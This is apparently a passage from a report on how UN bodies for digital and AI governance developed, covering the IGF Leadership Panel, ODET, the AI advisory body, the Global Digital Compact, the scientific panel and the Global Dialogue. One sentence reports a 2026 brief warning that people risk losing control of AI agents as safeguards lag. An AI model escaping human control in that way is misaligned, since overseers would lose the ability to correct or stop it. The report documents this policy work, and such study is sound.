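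The critics had more success on the question of the body's powers. In the Roadmap, Guterres had wanted the body to "coordinate" follow-up to the forum's discussions. When he appointed its ten members in August 2022, their task was to "highlight" the discussions and possible follow-up, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*. Governments, business, engineers and civil society each had two seats, and two more members sat at large. One of the ten, 'Gbenga Sesan, led the Paradigm Initiative, which had signed the milder letter.

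The IGF Leadership Panel's members elected Vinton Cerf of Google, who had sat on the 2018–19 High-level Panel, as their chair. Amandeep Singh Gill, who had run the High-level Panel's secretariat with Kurbalija, joined ex officio as Technology Envoy. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Leadership Panel Members* does not list Kurbalija.

In the IGF Leadership Panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025), the members credited themselves with raising the forum's profile and increasing its funding, including a private donation of $500,000 for 2025. They also recommended that their panel continue. Even by their own account, the panel advised and promoted the IGF but did not make policy for it. Digital Watch's *IGF Leadership Panel Event* (2025) records that in June 2025 Cerf was still calling for the forum to have a more permanent place in the UN and more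 effect on policy. By then there was little sign of the body at the top of global digital governance that the Just Net Coalition had feared.

### Digital Watch and the ranking of promises

Digital Watch's *Roadmap for digital cooperation* has a long report of the Roadmap's launch, a video summary and a feature called "Reading the Roadmap together", in which Kurbalija goes through the document on video. Readers could also see experts' annotations to the text and add their own. This was more useful than a news item to an official who had to work out what the UN had promised.

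The coverage again has small faults. The launch report lists eight areas that Guterres introduced, but it includes critical infrastructure where the UN's own list has AI. Either he left AI out of his speech or the rapporteur misheard. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* refers to "strong support" for IGF Plus, whereas Guterres only thought he saw momentum for it, though the Swiss president, Simonetta Sommaruga, spoke in favour of the model at the launch.

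The most original piece of work was Kurbalija's *Digital Roadmap*, an analysis that ranked the Roadmap's promises by the strength of their wording. Both its byline and Digital Watch's page name him as the author. *Digital Roadmap* first sorted the promises by who was to carry them out: Guterres, the UN's staff and agencies, or governments, companies and others. It then listed each group's promises from the strongest commitment to the weakest. The first group is shown below, with the outcome of each promise added on the right.

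| Order | Guterres's wording | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I will establish" | Digital inclusion coalition | Unclear |
| 2 | "I intend to appoint" | Technology Envoy in 2021 | Post first filled in 2021 |
| 3 | "I will work with UN entities to launch" | Network for digital training | Unclear |
| 4 | "I intend to establish" | AI advisory body | Set up in 2023 |
| 5 | "I support these measures … and intend to implement them as appropriate" | Changes to the IGF, including the high-level body | Leadership Panel appointed in 2022 |

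The verbs alone do not account for this order, since "I intend to" comes second and fourth and "I will" comes third. Kurbalija did not explain the order, but he may have placed the Envoy higher because that promise came with a date.

The ranking had mixed results as a forecast, though Kurbalija offered it only as a measure of commitment. Guterres filled the Envoy's post on time, but the high-level body, part of the weakest promise, came a year before the AI advisory body. All three came about in some form. The wording was perhaps a better guide to how much a promise might change. "As appropriate" left Guterres plenty of room, and he used it to give the Leadership Panel a milder task. However, three cases are too few to show a pattern.

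### Kurbalija's arguments after returning to the GIP

By the launch, Kurbalija was back in charge of both Diplo and the GIP, and free to criticise. He mainly argued that countries, companies and citizens had no single place to discuss a new technology and agree on rules for it. Rich countries and large technology companies therefore dealt with each other directly, leaving out most developing countries.

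Kurbalija used COVID-19 contact-tracing apps to illustrate how IGF Plus would work. Health and standards organisations, technology companies and researchers would meet in the open with governments and civil society, then send their recommendations to bodies that could act on them. He still included a help desk to assist small and developing countries in carrying out the recommendations, although Guterres had moved that function elsewhere. The example also assumes that those bodies would act on what they received, which the IGF had always struggled to achieve.

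He was less satisfied with the Roadmap on security, where he found few points for action and little role for anyone but governments. He praised Guterres for not mentioning blockchain, which many in the UN had seen three years earlier as a cure for all sorts of social problems. He wanted the UN to learn from other waves of "tech-hype" too, including AI.

Kurbalija doubted that AI needed governance of its own. The gaps Guterres had listed, such as poor representation and weak coordination, could apply to almost any digital issue. Kurbalija also noticed that the advisory body was to take account of "existing mandates and institutions". He read this as part of a wider shift towards governing AI through the law on human rights, liability, and data and consumer protection. He cited a European Union white paper that took a similar approach, though the EU was also considering new rules for high-risk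 uses.

His first point is sound, but a problem that AI shares with other technologies may still be more urgent for AI. The evidence for his second point is weak, because UN documents routinely promise to respect existing mandates, as the Panel's own terms of reference did, and Guterres made this promise while proposing a new body solely for AI.

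## The Technology Envoy's office and the UN bodies on AI that followed

Guterres raised the idea of a technology envoy before the Panel had done any real work. In the UN (2018) strategy on new technologies, an internal plan dated September 2018, he wrote that he "may consider" appointing one after the Panel had finished. The Panel's report says only that its members "understand" he may appoint an envoy, without recommending it. The Roadmap then promised one for 2021.

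The Panel did suggest what an envoy might do, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* quotes its list. The duties changed considerably over the next six years:

| Text | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 2019 report | Spot emerging problems; lightly coordinate governments, companies and others; help them comply with agreed norms; coordinate the UN's own work on technology; advise the Secretary-General; promote shared digital resources |
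| Roadmap, 2020 | Advise senior UN leaders on trends; facilitate dialogue; act as an advocate and "first port of call" for governments, companies and others |
| First appointment, 2021 | Lead the implementation of the Roadmap |
| ODET, 2025 | The Roadmap's duties, plus coordination across the UN and support for the Global Digital Compact |

The Panel's version of the envoy's role was the most ambitious. It included helping governments and companies comply with norms, which would have taken the envoy some way towards enforcement. None of the later texts include this duty. In 2021, the UN's *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology* tied the post to a single document. Coordinating the UN's own agencies, which the Panel had suggested, became a main duty again with ODET.

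### Hochschild, Spatolisano and Gill

Guterres appointed Fabrizio Hochschild, who had coordinated the follow-up to the Panel's report, as Technology Envoy in January 2021. The UN placed him on leave within days, and Guterres dismissed him after a yearlong investigation into sexual harassment allegations, Lederer reported for the Associated Press in *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims*. Hochschild had denied any wrongdoing, according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be* (2021).

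Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general, served as acting envoy until Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill in June 2022. Gill had run the Panel's secretariat with Kurbalija. The UN's *Mr. Amandeep Singh Gill of India* lists that job among his qualifications and also credits him with helping to secure agreed recommendations on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018 and a draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2020. When Guterres chose him, he was running a project on digital health and AI at the Graduate Institute in Geneva.

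The office he took over was small. At the end of November 2024 it had 11 positions, two of them vacant. Between January 2021 and November 2024 it received about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions, according to the UN's Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions. The European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave more than 60% of this. Switzerland, which had helped fund both the Panel and the GIP, gave $200,000, or less than 4%. The foundation co-founded by Melinda Gates, the Panel's co-chair, gave less than 2%.

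### How the office became ODET

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked Guterres to propose a new office that would build on the Envoy's and coordinate digital work across the UN. He asked for 16 posts on the UN's regular budget. Six would come from the Envoy's office, which had paid for them with voluntary contributions, and ten would be new.

The UN's budget advisers supported the six transfers and opposed all ten new posts for the time being. They wanted a fuller account of the UN's existing coordination groups so that the office would not duplicate them. The Panel had complained in 2019 that too many digital bodies overlapped, and the advisers worried that the office, though meant to coordinate those bodies, might add to the overlap.

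The General Assembly settled the matter in resolution 79/258, *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024), a budget resolution that also covered many other subjects. It adopted the resolution without a vote on 24 December. CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy, reports in *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* that delegates followed the advisers' guidance. On 1 January 2025 the Envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), still headed by Gill. It had a wider mandate and steadier funding, but hardly more staff.

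Guterres had wanted four of the 16 posts in Geneva, and the advisers supported only one. The UN's case for Geneva was that many of the agencies ODET had to coordinate were there, including those for telecommunications, health, labour and human rights. This is enough to explain the choice of Geneva without any influence from the GIP. ODET also has a base in Valencia, where it opened an AI governance laboratory in May 2026.

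### The High-level Advisory Body on AI

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, more than three years after promising one in the Roadmap. Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* records that it had 39 members, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, and a 12-month term. Gill was a member.

The High-level Advisory Body on AI that Guterres appointed in 2023 differed from the one he had described in 2020, which was to be partly a place for organisations to compare their work. Its members came from a similar range of fields but served in a personal capacity, as the Panel's members had. They spent most of their year designing other institutions. *Governing AI for Humanity*, their final report, was published on 19 September 2024 and proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on AI standards, a network for training,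 a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office within the UN Secretariat.

The reasons for such a body had changed less. In 2020 Guterres had complained that developing countries were missing from most of the prominent AI forums. The advisory body found that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the leading international AI initiatives, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

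The body could only make recommendations, and its work ended with the report. Two of its proposals, the scientific panel and the dialogue, now exist as UN bodies. The proposed fund is less advanced. Governments agreed in the Compact to consider one, and in 2025 Guterres reported on ways to use voluntary contributions to pay for AI training and infrastructure in developing countries. ODET does some of what an AI office would do, but it covers digital technology in general.

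### The Global Digital Compact

UN member states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body published its final report. They had negotiated the text by then, so the body's interim report, published months earlier, probably influenced it more than the final one.

Guterres had proposed the Compact in 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, a wider plan for reforming international cooperation. In the UN's *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), he named governing AI as one of three areas where cooperation was urgent. UN officials told the budget advisers that the Compact and the Roadmap had closely aligned themes and commitments, and that the Roadmap would remain a reference point for ODET.

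The Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, so no court can enforce it against a government. But governments negotiated it, which gives it more political weight than the Panel's report or the Roadmap. In it, they agreed to set up the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They will review the Compact in September 2027.

### The scientific panel

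The UN General Assembly worked out the details almost a year later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called it a timely and substantive step, given how hard it had become for governments to agree.

The resolution limits both new bodies to non-military AI, which excludes most of what the Panel had in mind when it said machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

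The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and publish an annual report, and can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can use it to present evidence to governments but not to tell them which laws to pass. The resolution does not let members inspect AI systems or demand information from companies, so they cannot carry out the audits that the High-level Panel recommended in 2019.

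The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and in March they elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They released a preliminary report on 1 July. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, security, human rights and children, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The members noted that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but may miss their chance if they wait until the evidence is firm. Their first full report is due in 2027.

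Their first brief, in September, dealt with the risk of people losing control of AI agents, which neither the Panel nor the Roadmap had discussed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief as a warning that safeguards were not keeping up with what the systems could do.

Some people doubt that the scientific panel is independent. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. The resolution requires candidates and members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not bar anyone who has them. A ban might exclude many of the people who know most about the technology.

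Governments could also put pressure on the panel, since they can nominate candidates and the Assembly appoints the members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues for a balance between political awareness and independence, because governments will not use assessments that ignore politics and nobody will trust scientists who take orders from governments.

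### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, civil society and researchers. Participants discuss cooperation and compare what they have tried, but they cannot adopt rules. The scientific panel presents its report at the meeting, which ends with a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

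The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170. On either count, far more countries took part than belong to the leading AI initiatives, so the Dialogue partly addressed the problem of representation.

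It is less clear that they agreed on much. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI could greatly help development, if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
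- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

The EJIL: Talk! article, by three legal scholars, disputes the third point. It found no reference to human rights in the statements submitted by Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, whereas the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. It concluded that human rights divided the participants, and that access to the technology was the one shared theme likely to produce commitments. A delegation might support human rights without mentioning them in a short statement, but the article's evidence does suggest that the co-chairs' summary overstates how firm the agreement was. The co-chairs acknowledged that views differed on the "scope, priorities and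 institutional forms" of AI governance.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is expected to achieve more than the first. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. These understandings will inform the review of the Compact that September, when the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the scientific panel in their present form.

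### Digital Watch, Diplo and Kurbalija

Digital Watch has followed all of these bodies, and its news items are more reliable than its permanent pages. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, its item on the opening meeting of September 2025, accurately sets out the Dialogue's mandate and timetable. Digital Watch also reproduces the full text of the Roadmap and of Guterres's 2023 brief on the Compact, so readers don't have to search UN websites for them.

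The page on ODET gives 2022 as the year the office was established. Hochschild became Envoy in 2021 and ODET opened in 2025, as the page says further down, so 2022 fits only Gill's appointment. The page also misstates the advisory body's finding on representation. It says that only seven countries take part in the seven leading initiatives, "leaving 118 countries" without a voice, which omits the 68 that belong to some of the initiatives but not all. In March 2026 the page still described events of spring 2025 as current.

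Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General's strategy on new technologies* (2018) summarises the strategy without mentioning an envoy, so a reader tracing the Envoy's post could miss that it began there. Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) concerns an International Telecommunication Union event that has a similar name to the UN's Global Dialogue but is separate from it.

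The GIP's role in these bodies is much less clear than its role in the Panel. Neither ODET's account of its history nor resolution 79/325 mentions the GIP, Diplo or Kurbalija. This is only weak evidence that they contributed nothing, since thousands of people and organisations gave input on the Compact and official texts rarely name contributors.

In 2020, Kurbalija expressed doubts about separate governance for AI. He was writing about the promised advisory body, but his doubts also apply to the two UN bodies that governments have since created solely for AI. Much of the Dialogue's agenda, such as human rights, skills shortages and incompatible national rules, is not unique to AI, which supports his point.

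### Whether the Panel was a precursor

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) traces its history to the Panel, the first entry in its *Key milestones* timeline. The timeline continues through the Roadmap, the advisory body and the Compact to the first Dialogue. It does not show that one event caused the next, and the office may have started it early to make its mandate look well founded.

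The Panel's link to the Envoy's post is well documented. The Panel suggested duties for an envoy, Guterres responded with the Roadmap, Hochschild's job was to carry out the Roadmap, and ODET took over the office. Guterres might well have appointed an envoy anyway, since he had the idea before the Panel did.

The Panel's link to the AI bodies is weaker. Guterres promised an advisory body in response to the Panel's recommendation on AI, and he eventually convened one. But resolution 79/325 cites the Compact and several other Assembly resolutions, not the Panel's report or the Roadmap. Two of those resolutions, from March and July 2024, were American and Chinese initiatives on AI, so both countries had their own reasons for bringing the subject to the UN.

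The timing also suggests other causes. Guterres took more than three years to set up the advisory body he had promised. He acted within a year of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI a concern for heads of government. The trouble in the Envoy's office may explain some of the delay, but Gill had been in the post for over a year when the body first met. UNESCO's member states had adopted their recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, which showed that nearly every government could agree on a text about AI.

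The scientific panel resembles the work of the AI summits more than anything the High-level Panel proposed. Governments at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety and asked Bengio to lead it. He now co-chairs the UN scientific panel. Gill similarly links the High-level Panel to the advisory body. By the time governments wanted the UN to act on AI, Guterres already had an envoy who had worked on the subject for years.
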